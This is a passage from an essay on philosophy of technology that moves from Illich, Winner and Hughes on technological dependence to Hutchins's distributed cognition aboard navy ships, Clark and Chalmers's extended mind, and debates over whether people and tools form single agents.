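Unlike Marx, Illich did not expect public ownership to help much. He imagined a country with free, fast public transport, in which even the president had no better claim to a seat than anyone else. The passengers would be equals, but they would be just as unable to get around by themselves. His remedy was a low speed limit. He claimed that wherever some vehicle went faster than about fifteen miles an hour, people became less equal and had less time. He admitted that little research existed on this, and it is hard to see why one figure should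 hold for both Chicago and a village in the Andes.

The idea of radical monopoly doesn't depend on that figure, and it doesn't imply that people are helpless. Illich held that only a political process could set the actual limits. Some monopolies are much easier to undo than others. Officials can quickly drop a rule that requires shoes, but it takes decades to bring homes and workplaces back within walking distance of each other.

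Ted Kaczynski, a former mathematics professor who killed three people with bombs, made a similar argument in *Industrial Society and Its Future*, which the *Washington Post* printed in 1995 after he offered to stop the attacks if it was published. He argued that a technology such as the car is optional at first, but changes society until people have to use it. He took much of his reasoning from Ellul. He also wrote in the essay that he had killed people to bring its message to the public.

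### Winner on ends that follow means

Illich's driver knows where he wants to go but gives up too much to get there. Langdon Winner, an American political theorist who had studied at Berkeley during the student protests of the 1960s, was more interested in cases where people's aims change as well. In December 1964 he heard a speaker there tell the crowd to put their bodies on the gears and levers of the machine and make it stop. Winner later saw a contradiction in those words, because people may have to fight an institution they are also fond of.

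His term for the change in aims is reverse adaptation. People normally choose means to suit their ends, but sometimes they adjust their ends to suit the means they have. Hanks and Hanks see this in education, where "educated" used to suggest wisdom and now suggests measurable, marketable skills. For example, a ministry that wants good schools might introduce tests because they are a cheap way to compare schools. Teachers would then spend more time on whatever the tests cover, and after some years parents and employers would take a good education to be whatever produces good scores. Ellul had noticed something similar when he wrote that aims fade from view as means multiply. Comfort had once been an obvious purpose of technology, but the scientists at Los Alamos gave it up and lived in a desert for their experiments.

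Not every change of aim is a loss. A woman who learns the piano comes to want to play pieces she had never heard of, and nobody would say the piano has distorted her aims. Whether a change is a loss seems to depend on whether people can still compare the new aim with the old one and go back. Teachers who remember what the tests were for can argue for dropping them, but if the school's funding depends on the scores, they may have to carry on anyway.

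Winner also described a technological imperative, which means that existing technologies force later decisions. Son gives the example of a nuclear power station. Before construction starts, voters can easily refuse both the station and its waste. Once the station has run, they can turn against nuclear power and close it, but the waste still has to be stored. Leaving it unstored is possible but not a reasonable option. Voters therefore have full control only while the decision to build is still open.

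Nuclear power in the United States shows how much a technology may owe to politicians. Hanks and Hanks recount that in 1957 Congress capped what the operator of a nuclear plant would have to pay after an accident, because full insurance would have been prohibitively expensive. They take this as a case of powerful institutions overriding public resistance. They may well be right, but the case is poor evidence that nuclear power followed its own course, because private firms needed a special law before they would invest, and Congress could have voted against it.

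This is close to Winner's own complaint, as Son reports it, that Ellul had ignored human agency. In Winner's view, people let technology get out of control by overlooking the political side of what they took to be technical matters. He therefore called technology only semiautonomous, meaning that it drifts without a fixed direction and has no life of its own. He compared technologies to legislation because both shape the pattern of people's lives, and he wanted designs that allow for public participation and later changes of mind. The comparison is weaker when it comes to undoing a technology, because a parliament can debate a motorway network as carefully as a law but can't remove the network just by voting to repeal it.

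### Bicycles, petrol from coal and striking airport workers

Scholars who studied particular inventions found far more choice than Ellul had allowed for. In 1987 Trevor Pinch and Wiebe Bijker wrote about the bicycle of the 1880s, when the high-wheeled model competed with lower designs. Riders disagreed about which was better, and efficiency could not settle the matter until they had decided what a bicycle was for. Athletic young men liked the high wheel partly because it was dangerous, which also made it unsuitable for older riders and women in long skirts. The air-filled tyre was introduced to reduce vibration, which sporting cyclists did not consider a problem, and they adopted it only when other riders started winning races on it. In Son's summary of their finding, the modern design became standard because people came to see the bicycle as transport instead of sport.

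Son replies on Ellul's behalf that the bicycle is irrelevant because Ellul was writing about the whole technical system, which keeps growing whichever bicycle people prefer, much as evolution continues whichever species does well. This is fair to Ellul, who did not claim that every device could take only one form. But if any outcome for a single technology is compatible with the autonomy of the whole, then the many stories Ellul's defenders tell about single technologies cannot support that autonomy either.

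The bicycle is not evidence that the general public controlled the design, either, because the opinions that shaped it came mostly from potential buyers. Pedestrians had to make way for whatever bicycles the riders chose.

The historian Thomas Hughes took a position between the two sides. He argued that people can shape a technical system most easily while it is young and small. As it grows, firms sink money into it, engineers build careers on it and customers organise their lives around it, and it gains what he called momentum. One of his cases was the German chemical industry. Before the First World War the firm BASF learned to make ammonia under very high pressure. It then looked for other uses for its expensive equipment and specialist staff. The firm and its successor, IG Farben, went on to make wood alcohol and then petrol from coal. The petrol cost too much to compete with ordinary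 petrol, and in 1933 the company made an agreement with the new Nazi government that guaranteed it a price. Nothing compelled the managers to take any of these steps, but each time they had more to lose by stopping.

Momentum explains much of what impressed Ellul without requiring a system that sets its own course. It also suggests that people are likely to succeed in changing a technology's direction early on, or later at much greater expense. Size alone does not determine how hard a technology is to stop. The Moon programme was one of the largest technical projects in history, but it ended within a few years because a single customer paid for it and few people needed it in their daily lives. Cars are harder to stop because millions of customers depend on them every day and no single customer can end their use.

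Pieper also tries to be fair to both sides. He adapts an idea from Luhmann and describes technology as functional simplification, which means picking out a chain of causes and effects that people can repeat without attending to everything else. A driver can turn the key without thinking about carbon dioxide or the miners who dug the ore. Pieper distinguishes the chain's physical links, which follow laws nobody can break, from its social links, such as wages, terms of trade and borders, which people could arrange differently.

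Pieper argues that extension theories mainly cover the physical links, and he concludes that technology is never purely an extension of a universal human being. He also holds that social arrangements are part of a technology, not just its surroundings. For the same reason, he objects to declaring technology out of control, which he says mistakes a social arrangement for a physical mechanism. When airport workers strike or protesters close the road to a copper mine, the technology stops, which shows that it depended on other people's cooperation. Pieper adds that the authorities may then use force to restart it.

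The claim that technology consists of social arrangements goes too far if it means that the physical part has no independence. A driver with a full tank can still cover 300 kilometres on the day that workers at every refinery go on strike, although she can't a week later.

### Competition and dependence

The evidence in these writings supports the claim that people lose the power to refuse a technology in two ways, which need different remedies. All of it can be explained without supposing that technology has a will, as the machines seemed to have in Butler's letter of 1863.

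One is competition, which the writer who feared machines in *Erewhon* had already described. Hanks and Hanks cite Japan, whose rulers restricted firearms because guns undermined the position of the samurai. Historians disagree about how far the restriction went, but the rulers could maintain it while the country was isolated. When foreign powers threatened Japan in the nineteenth century, it went back to making guns. Hanks and Hanks take this as a sign of a general tendency towards technical progress. A simpler explanation is that a country can do without guns only as long as its enemies do too, or stay away. In such a case, rivals can recover the power to refuse a technology by agreeing to refuse it together, provided that each can check that the others comply.

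The other is dependence, as with Illich's driver. Agreeing to give up their cars would not help drivers, because the shops and workplaces would still be too far away. They would first need something to use instead, so it matters whether anyone has kept the footpaths and the local clinic going.

Competition often leads to dependence. Suppose a farmer would prefer to keep ploughing with horses, but his neighbours buy tractors and sell their grain for less, so he buys one too. At that point they could all still agree to go back. Twenty years later, the blacksmith has retired, the pasture has been planted with wheat and nobody in the district knows how to train a plough horse, so they could not go back quickly even if everyone wanted to. The tractor company has gained customers and some influence over prices and repairs, so Lewis was right to look for people who benefit. But the company cannot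 order the district back to horses, and neither can anyone else, so nobody has gained the power the farmers lost.

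## Thinking with notebooks and ship's instruments, 1994–1998

Ellul and Winner wrote about whole societies, which are too large to observe directly. In the 1990s, researchers in cognitive science, the study of how minds process information, looked at much smaller combinations of people and tools. The anthropologist Edwin Hutchins (1995), in *Cognition in the Wild*, argued that a ship's crew and its instruments can think as a unit. The philosophers Clark and Chalmers (1998), in *The Extended Mind*, argued that a notebook can be part of its owner's mind, a claim Butler had made half in jest about the pocket-book. Both theories place some thinking outside the head, but they support very different answers to the question of whose power the tools increase.

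### Fixing a ship's position

Hutchins traced his book to a day in November 1980 that he spent on the navigation bridge of a US Navy ship bound for Seattle. He was aboard to study the sailors who ran the steam engines, but he was a navigator himself and wanted to know how the bridge crew worked. He later went to sea on several other ships to find out.

Near the coast, a crew of that period found the ship's position from landmarks. A sailor on each side of the ship sighted a lighthouse or tower through an alidade, a telescopic sight over a compass dial, and read off its bearing, its direction in degrees clockwise from north. Each sailor reported the number over a telephone headset. Another sailor, the bearing timer, told them when to take readings and wrote the numbers in a log. The plotter then set the arm of a protractor called a hoey to each bearing, laid it on the chart so that the arm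 passed through the printed landmark, and drew a pencil line along the arm.

The ship had to be somewhere on that line. A line from another landmark crossed it, and the crossing gave the ship's position, or "fix". Navigators try to plot three lines, because two lines nearly always cross somewhere, even if one is wrong. Three lines usually form a triangle, which is small if the bearings are good and large if there is a mistake.

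Hutchins described this as a computation that moves from one medium to the next. The direction of the lighthouse starts as an angle on a dial and becomes a spoken number, a written number, an angle on the hoey and finally a pencil line. Each sailor only has to read, speak, write or draw, but together they solve a trigonometry problem. In a later essay, *Enaction, Imagination, and Insight*, Hutchins (2010) wrote that a group may have cognitive properties that differ from those of any person in it, much as a brain has properties that no single brain cell has.

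"Cognitive" here covers remembering, calculating and catching errors. A team can do all of these without being aware of anything as a team, so one can accept the claim without believing that the crew has a mind of its own.

### The three-minute rule

Once the plotter has two positions, he can work out the ship's speed. Suppose the ship has moved 1,500 yards in three minutes. With pencil and paper, he would convert the yards to nautical miles and the minutes to hours, and then divide. Navigators usually just take the yards covered in three minutes, drop two zeros and read the result as knots (nautical miles per hour), which gives 15 knots here.

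The short cut works because a nautical mile happens to be very nearly 2,000 yards and three minutes is a twentieth of an hour. A ship that covers *d* yards in three minutes covers 20*d* yards in an hour, which is 20*d*/2,000, or *d*/100, nautical miles. The rule doesn't work for a four-minute interval, since 1,500 yards in four minutes is 11.25 knots, not 15. It gives a slightly high answer even at three minutes. Practical Sailor's *Time Check* puts the nautical mile at 6,076 feet, or about 2,025 yards, so the ship's true speed is about 14.8 knots.

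In practice the plotter hardly handles numbers. He sets the points of a pair of dividers on the two positions, then moves the dividers to a scale marked in yards. The label under the far point gives the distance, and he reads it without its last two zeros to get the speed. He doesn't have to divide, because whoever first combined a yard scale with a three-minute interval had already done the division for later navigators. According to Hutchins, nearly all navigators can use the rule, but few know why it works.

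AcaWiki's *The technology of team navigation*, a summary of a 1990 chapter by Hutchins, reports his conclusion that such tools do not amplify a person's abilities but replace a hard task with an easier one. Kapp's axe fits this description badly, because it makes a blow stronger. Although the dividers do not improve the navigator's arithmetic, they still increase his capacity, since he can find the ship's speed in seconds. But that capacity depends on an arrangement he may not understand. If the Navy switched to fixes every four minutes, a navigator who knew only the rule could not adjust it.

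### When the gyrocompass failed

Hutchins happened to be filming on the bridge of a large ship when its main gyrocompass failed as it was entering a narrow channel. A gyrocompass finds true north by means of a spinning wheel instead of a magnet. While it worked, the sailors could read true bearings directly. Without it, they could measure a landmark's direction only relative to the ship's bow, and somebody had to add four numbers to get a bearing that the plotter could use:

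true bearing = compass heading + deviation + variation + relative bearing

The compass heading is the direction of the bow according to the magnetic compass. Deviation is the compass error caused by the ship's magnetism. It changes with the heading, and the crew could look it up on a card near the helm. Variation is the difference between magnetic north and true north in that area. Suppose the compass reads 225 degrees, deviation is 3, variation is 14, and the lighthouse lies 238 degrees clockwise from the bow. These add up to 480, and subtracting a full circle of 360 gives a true bearing of 120 degrees.

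Each line now took three additions, so a fix took nine instead of none. The crew plotted thirty-eight lines using various versions of the formula, all of which mistakenly left out deviation, which was three degrees on their heading. For a landmark one nautical mile away, that error puts the line about a hundred yards out.

The plotter found the missing number. He had been swearing at the size of his triangles, and began sliding the hoey around on the chart to see which lines would make them smaller. For two of the landmarks he turned the arm slightly clockwise. While setting it for the third, he caught his breath and stopped. He checked the card by the helm, came back and said they should add three to everything, and the next triangle was small. Hutchins suggests that the plotter reached the idea partly through his hands, because he could feel the clockwise turn while looking at a scale on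 which clockwise means a larger number. Hutchins calls this speculation, and admits that the analysis in his 1995 book, which left out the plotter's body, could not explain the discovery.

When the plotter announced the correction, the bearing timer asked whether it was needed because they were taking relative bearings. The plotter said no, it was because of the ship's southwest heading. The timer's mistake would not have affected that round of fixes, since he could still add three correctly even if he misunderstood the reason for it.

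The crew also changed how they shared the arithmetic, but this change came about very differently. A sum of four numbers can be split up in many ways. For example, one man could add the three numbers that depend on the ship and call out the total, and another could then add the relative bearing of each landmark. That takes five additions for each fix instead of nine. Hutchins (1991), in *Organizing Work by Adaptation*, found that parts of the crew's response looked like conscious planning, but the new division of mental labour did not. Each man adapted to what his own job seemed to require, and together these adaptations produced an arrangement that most people would assume a designer or the crew had thought out. Hutchins concluded that the organisation discovered the solution before any of its members did.

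Suppose the plotter is still drawing when the next reading comes in, and the timer, who has the compass heading in front of him, adds it to the reading before passing the number on. The plotter now has less to do and begins to expect the partial sum. After a few rounds, each has a regular share of the work, although neither suggested it.

"Discovered" may still be too strong. It is much harder to show from a film that nobody had noticed a new arrangement than that nobody announced one. Hutchins later accepted a related criticism, that the book said too little about the people on the bridge, and he called its account of how thinking arises from people and their surroundings "profoundly incomplete".

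### Turning shapes in Tetris

Clark and Chalmers took their opening example from the video game Tetris. Shapes made of four squares fall down a screen one at a time, and the player turns them and moves them sideways to fill complete rows. For *On Distinguishing Epistemic from Pragmatic Action*, Kirsh and Maglio (1994) recorded every keystroke their players made.

Players turned their pieces more often than they would have needed to if they had decided where each piece should go before moving it. A piece with four possible orientations would then have needed between zero and three 90-degree turns, or one and a half on average. Players occasionally started turning a piece within a tenth of a second, before all of it had appeared on the screen, when they could hardly have known where to put it.

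Kirsh and Maglio explained the extra turns as epistemic actions, which are physical actions that mainly serve to make thinking quicker, easier or more reliable. They contrasted these with pragmatic actions, which bring a person physically closer to a goal. A player who turns a half-visible piece can see its full shape 150 to 300 milliseconds sooner than one who waits. Players were more likely to do this when they could not yet identify the piece, even from the column in which it appeared. When the column was enough to identify the piece, they turned it no more than usual. Yet none of them reported noticing that different pieces start in different columns.

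Kirsh and Maglio also estimated how much time a player saves by rotating a piece on the screen instead of imagining the rotation. Rotating it 90 degrees on the screen could take as little as 100 milliseconds, and they allowed another 200 for choosing the button. They estimated that imagining the same rotation took 800 to 1,200 milliseconds, which Clark and Chalmers rounded to 1,000.

This comparison probably exaggerates the saving. The estimate for imagined turns came from a pilot test in which three players pressed a button to show whether two shapes matched, so their times included looking at both shapes and choosing a button. Kirsh and Maglio report that the times rose steadily with the angle between the shapes, but the scale of their graph runs only from 0.6 to 1.3 seconds for angles up to half a turn. On those figures, an extra quarter turn added at most about 0.35 seconds, not much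 longer than pressing the button takes.

The evidence from the early turns does not depend on this estimate and is the better reason to think that players use the screen to help them think. It is less clear whether experts do this more than beginners. Maglio and Kirsh reported in *Epistemic Action Increases With Skill* that people undid a larger share of their moves as they improved, but later data from players with a wider range of skill suggest the opposite.

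### The parity principle

In his foreword to Andy Clark's *Supersizing the Mind*, David Chalmers credits Clark with the inspiration for their article. Clark had given him a draft in March 1995 that already contained the Tetris example. According to a note in the article, the two men are listed in order of how strongly they believed its central thesis.

Clark and Chalmers asked readers to compare three people who have to judge whether a shape fits a slot. The first imagines turning the shape. The second can also press a button to make a computer turn it on a screen. The third lives in the future and has a brain implant that turns the shape as fast as the computer would. Clark and Chalmers thought the implant's work was clearly as much a part of thinking as ordinary imagination. The computer does the same work as the implant, and the only obvious difference is that it sits outside the skull.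 Anyone who says this difference settles the matter is assuming the point in dispute.

They drew from this what later writers call the parity principle. Under this principle, if part of the world functions as a process that we would readily count as part of someone's thinking if it happened inside the head, then it is part of that person's thinking. We judge what happens outside the head by whatever standard we already apply inside it, without needing the principle to define thinking. A reader who would not count the implant's work as thinking can therefore accept the principle and still reject the conclusion about the button.

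Clark and Chalmers then considered the objection that real thinking is portable, since people take their brains everywhere but can put down a calculator. They agreed that the abilities people always have with them deserve study in their own right. But they argued that such abilities need only be reliably available, and that a slide rule is reliable enough for an engineer who always wears one on his belt. The brain is not perfectly reliable either, since people temporarily lose some of its abilities when they sleep or get drunk.

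### Otto and Inga

The Tetris example concerns a process that lasts less than a second. Someone could agree that the button does part of the player's thinking and still hold that beliefs, desires and other mental states are all in the brain. Clark and Chalmers answered this with a story about two people who want to see an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art in New York.

Clark and Chalmers imagined two people who want to go to a museum. Inga thinks for a moment, remembers that it is on 53rd Street and walks there. Otto has Alzheimer's disease, so he carries a notebook everywhere, writes down whatever he learns and looks things up when he needs them. He finds the address in the notebook and walks to 53rd Street too. Inga believed the museum was on 53rd Street even before she recalled it, since people have many beliefs that they are not thinking about at a given moment. Clark and Chalmers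 argued that Otto likewise believed it before he opened the notebook.

Their argument goes from equal function to equal status:

1. Inga's stored memory counts as a belief because of the role it plays. She can get at it when she needs it, and together with what she wants, it explains what she does.
2. The entry in the notebook plays the same role for Otto.
3. That the entry is outside his skin does not by itself make any difference to that role.
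4. The entry is therefore one of Otto's beliefs, even while the notebook is shut.

One could say instead that Otto believes only that the address is in his notebook, and that he learns where the museum is by reading it. Clark and Chalmers found this needlessly complicated. Otto uses the notebook all day, so every explanation of his behaviour would need an extra step about the notebook, which they thought as unnecessary as explaining Inga's actions by her beliefs about her own memory. They also imagined a twin of Otto who is physically identical from the skin inwards but once wrote down 51st Street by mistake, and so walks there. If the two men have different beliefs, the difference can lie only in their notebooks.

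Not everything a person can look up is a belief. Clark and Chalmers listed four features that make Otto's notebook a clear case of belief. He rarely acts on a matter the notebook covers without consulting it. He can get at the information easily. He accepts it automatically. He also consciously accepted it in the past, which is why it is in the notebook. They were unsure whether a belief needs this last feature, because people may pick up some beliefs without noticing. Information that a tourist checks once in a guidebook fails the test. In 1998 Clark and Chalmers thought the internet would probably fail it too, except for someone unusually reliant on computers and unusually trusting.

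Clark and Chalmers concluded that a person, like a mind, can extend beyond the body. In their view, Otto himself is best regarded as a combination of a living organism and a notebook. If that is right, Otto finds the museum by his own powers, just as Inga does.

### A larger person or a thinking team

Clark and Chalmers cited Hutchins in support of their view, and he too thought that psychologists had drawn the boundary of thinking in the wrong place. But Clark and Chalmers move the boundary of the person outwards, so that Otto has more abilities than his brain alone would give him. Hutchins argued that researchers had credited the head with abilities that really belong to a person working with other people and tools. On his view, the individual sailor has fewer abilities of his own than one might suppose.

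Judged by the four features of Otto's case, the readings and the log are not the plotter's stored beliefs in the way that the notebook entries are Otto's. Each bearing he receives is new, so he cannot have accepted it in the past. Nor did he accept his colleagues' numbers automatically after the gyrocompass failed, since he spent much of his time looking for the mistake. Once he has drawn the lines, he knows where the ship is, but the team has worked it out together.

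A critic might suggest that the captain has absorbed the whole team as Otto has absorbed his notebook. Clark and Chalmers allowed for something similar, since they thought that one partner in a very close couple could hold some of the other's beliefs, and that a waiter at a favourite restaurant might hold a regular customer's beliefs about his favourite meals. But if the waiter's memory is part of the customer's mind, it is also part of the waiter's own, and the waiter has aims and may take a job elsewhere. Otto cannot be an extension of his notebook's mind, because it has none. When the outside part is a person, we cannot tell from how the parts work together which person is an extension of the other. Butler had already raised the same problem by counting a coachman among another man's organs.

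The difference matters for the claim that technological power is human power. Otto has good reason to say that what the notebook adds is his own, but no sailor can say this about all of the team's thinking. A team may also do something none of its members intends.

The gyrocompass failure is only a mild case of this. Nobody planned the new division of labour, but it served an aim the whole crew shared, which was to get a good position fix. Hutchins did not show that a crew can acquire an aim of its own. A system produces a result that none of its people want only when something else goes wrong, such as the competition described in *Erewhon*.

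Hutchins's study also weakens one of Ellul's arguments. Ellul thought that technique was beyond anyone's control partly because managers, inventors and officials each understood only a small piece of it. Each man on the bridge also does only a small piece of the work, and many of them could not explain the three-minute rule, but the captain can still turn the ship. He needs to know where it is and to have a crew that will carry out his orders, but he doesn't need to know how each of them arrives at his number. So the fact that everyone understands only a part of a whole economy doesn't show that nobody is in the captain's position there, though it may still be true that nobody is.

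### Who directs the notebook and the ship

Otto decides for himself to visit the museum. He can also correct an entry if something makes him doubt it, and his twin would presumably start to doubt his own notebook when he found no museum on 51st Street. But the entry counts as a belief partly because Otto accepts it automatically, and the more automatically he accepts it, the less likely he is to check it. The plotter found the error because he was much more suspicious of his instruments than Otto is of his notebook. So a tool can become more fully part of a person's mind while the person's control over it weakens. Inga has the same difficulty with her memory, since she cannot easily check it against anything else.

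Anyone who can reach into Otto's pocket can take his notebook. Clark and Chalmers answered a similar worry by pointing out that a surgeon could tamper with Inga's brain, but far more people are able to steal a notebook than to operate on a brain. They also suggested that interfering with a person's surroundings may sometimes be as morally serious as interfering with the person. If so, Otto would have a stronger complaint against the thief, but he would still be unable to find the museum without his notebook.

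Otto can hardly refuse to use a notebook, because without one he would lose most of what he knows. Illich's driver is similarly dependent, but because other people had moved the shops and workplaces rather than because of an illness. Any stationer can sell Otto a new notebook, so no stationer gains much power over him, although a new notebook won't replace what he wrote in the old one.

The Navy tells the captain where to go, and he sets the course. The sailors may have no interest in the voyage, but they all work to find the ship's position because that is their job. Several of them can catch a mistake. The plotter can reject a bad fix, which he can recognize by a large triangle even if every lookout is sure of his reading. In the seafarers' forum thread *The Technology of Team Navigation*, someone who had seen the work done on US Navy bridges between 1972 and 1987 commented on Hutchins's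 description, adding that another team plotted the position by radar at the same time, as a comparison and a backup. The captain can order the ship to stop, but a large ship travels a long way before it does, so in a narrow channel his control depends on getting a good fix early enough.

The Navy can take the ship away from its captain or move any sailor to another post, but it lost the gyrocompass because the instrument broke. A sailor who refuses to take bearings faces punishment, so he has much less power to refuse than the operator of a hired excavator, who can resign. The Navy had kept the power to do without a gyrocompass, since the ship still had a magnetic compass, a card of deviations and a crew who had all once learned the formula. But the crew had grown used to reading true bearings directly, and they drew thirty-eight lines in a narrow channel before one of them remembered the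 missing term.

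## Whether a person and a machine can act as one agent, 2001–2023

Since 2001 philosophers have argued about whether a tool outside the body is ever part of a person's mind, and about whether a person and a tool can form a single agent, which acts and answers for what it does. Someone can accept extended minds and reject extended agents. For example, a ship's crew and instruments can work out its position together, but if the ship runs aground, only the people have to explain themselves. The dispute about agents bears more directly on whose power a machine adds to.

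### Causing a thought and being part of one

Fred Adams and Ken Aizawa had been criticising the idea of extended minds since 2001. In *Defending the Bounds of Cognition*, they accuse Clark and others of concluding that an object is part of someone's thinking merely because it is coupled to the thinker, meaning that the two interact closely, as a pencil does with the person doing sums. They call this the coupling-constitution fallacy. To illustrate it, they ask why the pencil thought that two and two make four, and give the answer they think Clark is committed to, that it was coupled to the mathematician. They also point out that the nerves that make a muscle contract are coupled to the muscle but are not part of it.

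Adams and Aizawa are right that the conclusion doesn't follow from coupling alone, but Clark and Chalmers may never have thought it did. In a reply printed alongside Adams and Aizawa's chapter, Clark wrote that it is just as crazy to expect a single neuron in a monkey's brain to think. The neuron belongs to a system that thinks, and he had asked only what it takes for a notebook to belong to one. He again answered that the notebook's entries must play the role of stored memories, and that coupling matters only because it gives them that role. Critics can reject this account of what beliefs are, but Clark has made no logical error.

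Adams and Aizawa offer their own account of what makes a process mental, though they admit that psychology has no settled one. They hold that a mental process must involve some content that does not come from convention. A stop sign means "stop" because people have agreed that it does, and the words in a notebook get their meaning the same way. A brain state can be about a tree without any such agreement. They add that brains and tools process information by different principles, and that tools have little in common even with each other. A science of both would have to cover DVD players, rocks and pieces of string. They present this as what the evidence now supports, and allow that minds could extend beyond the brain in some other possible world.

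Clark answered the point about convention with imaginary Martians, who can store exact pictures of pages of text and read them later. The stored text gets its meaning from convention, but most people would still call it part of the Martians' memory. If so, conventional meaning cannot disqualify Otto's entries. The example doesn't answer the point about science, because psychologists could study one extra organ more easily than the full range of items a stationer sells.

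### Aids, scaffolds and parts

Robert Rupert argued in 2004 that it is simpler to say that people like Otto think in their brains while depending heavily on things around them. On this view, their thinking is embedded in its surroundings but does not extend into them. He cited two findings about human memory. People who have learned to pair one word with another find it harder to learn a new partner for the same word, because the old pair interferes. They also remember paired words better if they came up with a link between them than if they only read one. Otto's notebook has neither feature, since he can cross out an old entry, and a sentence he copied is as legible as one he composed. Rupert concluded that psychologists would lose useful generalizations if they counted the notebook as memory, and would gain nothing they could not get by calling it an aid.

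In *Supersizing the Mind*, published in 2008, Clark replied that such details don't decide what counts as remembering. If a woman's old memories never interfered with new ones, psychologists would be fascinated, but they wouldn't say she had no memory. He also conceded, more importantly for the question of power, that thinking is centred on the organism even when it extends beyond it, because it is mainly the brain that finds outside resources and fits them together. On that view, Otto and his notebook are not equal partners, because it was Otto who took up the notebook.

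Richard Menary and John Sutton defended extended minds without claiming that a notebook works like a brain. They argued that outside resources are useful because they work differently. Memories in the brain fade and blend, whereas marks on paper remain stable, and people can rearrange them and pass them on. Someone who multiplies two long numbers on paper uses the page to do what her memory does badly. Menary and Sutton therefore did not need to deny Rupert's findings. But they also gave up the similarity that was Clark and Chalmers's main reason for counting the notebook as part of the mind, and Rupert could reply that people want an aid to do what the brain cannot.

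Kim Sterelny, a philosopher of biology, thought the argument about boundaries had distracted from more interesting differences. He pointed out that cooking has let people manage with weaker jaws and shorter guts than their ancestors, but a soup pot is not part of anyone's digestive system. He called this kind of outside support scaffolding: thinking depends on it, but it is not part of the mind. Sterelny compared supports by how far people trust them, whether one person or many use them, and how closely a support and its user have adapted to each other. Otto's notebook is highly trusted, closely fitted to him and used by nobody else. A tide table in a harbour office is useful to every sailor in port but isn't adapted to any particular one. Most supports fall between these extremes, so the notebook is a poor guide to the rest.

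His comparison is more useful for understanding power than a decision about where the mind ends would be. If many people use a tide table, a misprint may mislead all of them, but any one of them may notice it and warn the others. Nobody else reads Otto's notebook, so nobody else is likely to catch an error in it. An aid closely fitted to one person is also harder to replace, whether or not it has become part of her mind.

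### Hanson and Giere on who acts

Zed Adams (not Fred Adams) and Maher, in *Cognitive Spread*, deny that the main argument for extended minds commits the fallacy. They think thinking can spread across a person and a tool only if the system as a whole takes responsibility for its meaningful activity. It is hard to see how Otto's notebook could contribute to that, because it can only contain a correction, while Otto can withdraw the entry and apologise for it.

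F. Allan Hanson (2009), in *Beyond the Skin Bag*, argues that the agent that carries out an action includes every person and thing needed to do it. When a student looks up a book in a library's online catalogue, the agent consists of the student, the database, and the hardware and software between them. On this view, a man with a gun is a different agent from the same man without one. Hanson calls these combinations extended agencies and holds that moral responsibility belongs to each of them as a whole.

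Hanson's main example is a murder in which one man lures the victim into the street and another runs him down with a car. Hanson grants that only the two men know what they are doing and could choose otherwise. But he says this is not enough for responsibility, because nobody can be responsible for running a man down unless it happens, and it could not have happened without the car. He concludes that the men and the car are responsible together. He treats good deeds the same way. If one woman climbs down a well on a rope to save a toddler and another pulls them both out, the women and the rope share responsibility for the rescue.

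The argument shows that the killing would not have happened without the car, but it doesn't show that the car shares responsibility for it. The killing also required the victim to be in the street, and nobody would hold him jointly responsible for his own murder. Replying to an earlier version of Hanson's argument in *Human moral responsibility is moral responsibility enough*, Giere (2008) had already made the general point that an object can be causally necessary to an outcome without being morally responsible for it. Hanson leaves out the petrol, the weather and the oxygen because they made too little difference or are always there. That is sensible, but it makes what counts as part of an extended agency depend on what an observer finds worth mentioning.

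Hanson also describes a girl who learns to ride a bicycle, then to drive a car, and later becomes President and can order a nuclear attack. She is the same person throughout, but her responsibilities grow enormously, which Hanson explains by saying that there are three different agents. A simpler explanation is that her capacity has grown, so she can do more harm by being careless. If she were literally a new agent each time, then her father's early warnings to look before riding into the street were given to someone else.

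Hanson is more persuasive about remedies. When a court suspends a reckless driver's licence, or a parent takes away a toy that a child has been using as a weapon, he sees a penalty aimed at the combination of person and tool. Often the combination is what needs to change, and separating a person from a tool may be quicker than improving either. But the court has found fault with the driver, so the suspension also covers any other car she might borrow, and her husband can still use the same car.

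Ronald Giere, a philosopher of science, agreed with Hutchins that people and instruments can think as a system. His favourite example was the Hubble Space Telescope, which produces knowledge of distant galaxies only with the help of computers and many scientists. In *Computation and Agency in Scientific Cognition* (2003), he saw no need to say that such a system has a distributed mind or consciousness. In *The Role of Agency in Distributed Cognitive Systems* (2006), he concluded that its human parts are its only sources of agency. Unlike the telescope, an astronomer has interests, and can lose interest in one galaxy and turn to another.

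Giere (2004), in *The Problem of Agency in Scientific Distributed Cognitive Systems*, treats the matter as a choice of theory, based on which description of such systems best suits the study of science, and not as a fact his opponents had overlooked. If agency means acting for aims that one has and can revise, he made the right choice. But his conclusion is quite limited, because it places all the agency in a group of hundreds of people without showing which of them, if any, can stop the project.

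### Feeling that one acts

Another argument for treating only the human part as an agent starts from conscious experience. People usually feel that their actions come from them and take some effort. They use this feeling to tell what they did from what merely happened to them, and so to reflect on whether they should have done it. If an autonomous agent must have such experience, then Otto is one and Otto-plus-notebook is not, unless consciousness also extends into the notebook. Chalmers himself argued in 2019 that it doesn't, because information is conscious only if it is directly available for guiding whatever a person does. Information in a notebook isn't directly available, since it must first pass through the eye and the visual parts of the brain. Chalmers can therefore hold that Otto's belief is partly in the notebook even though his consciousness is entirely in his head.

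This gives a good reason to doubt that a notebook or an excavator is an agent. It is less useful for finding out who did what, because the feeling of acting can be wrong in both directions. In 1853 Michael Faraday studied people at séances who believed that a table was turning by itself under their hands. He put layers of card between their hands and the table, and showed that the hands moved first. The opposite mistake could happen with a wheelchair that responds to signals from its user's brain. Suppose that she means to turn left, but an error makes the wheelchair steer itself, and it also turns left. She may feel that she steered, even though the wheelchair would have turned left if she had meant to go right.

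Some devices might also change how far their users qualify as agents. In *AI-Extended Moral Agency?*, Telakivi, Kokkonen and colleagues (2025) consider wearable devices and apps that use AI to do part of a person's thinking. They define a moral agent as someone who can choose freely, use moral reasons to work out what she ought to do, and act on the result. They then imagine six users, three who gain one of these abilities from a device and three who lose one.

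Riku cannot recognise other people's emotions, so he often upsets them without noticing. He starts wearing a helmet that detects feelings from faces, movements and tones of voice, and learns to take those feelings into account. Others can then fairly blame him if he ignores them. Reko has all three abilities but too much to do, so he gets an assistant that plans his days and drafts his messages. This works well at first, but after a while he feels that the assistant has already made his decisions for him. Telakivi and colleagues think that he has lost the ability to choose freely, and that others can no longer judge him as they did before.

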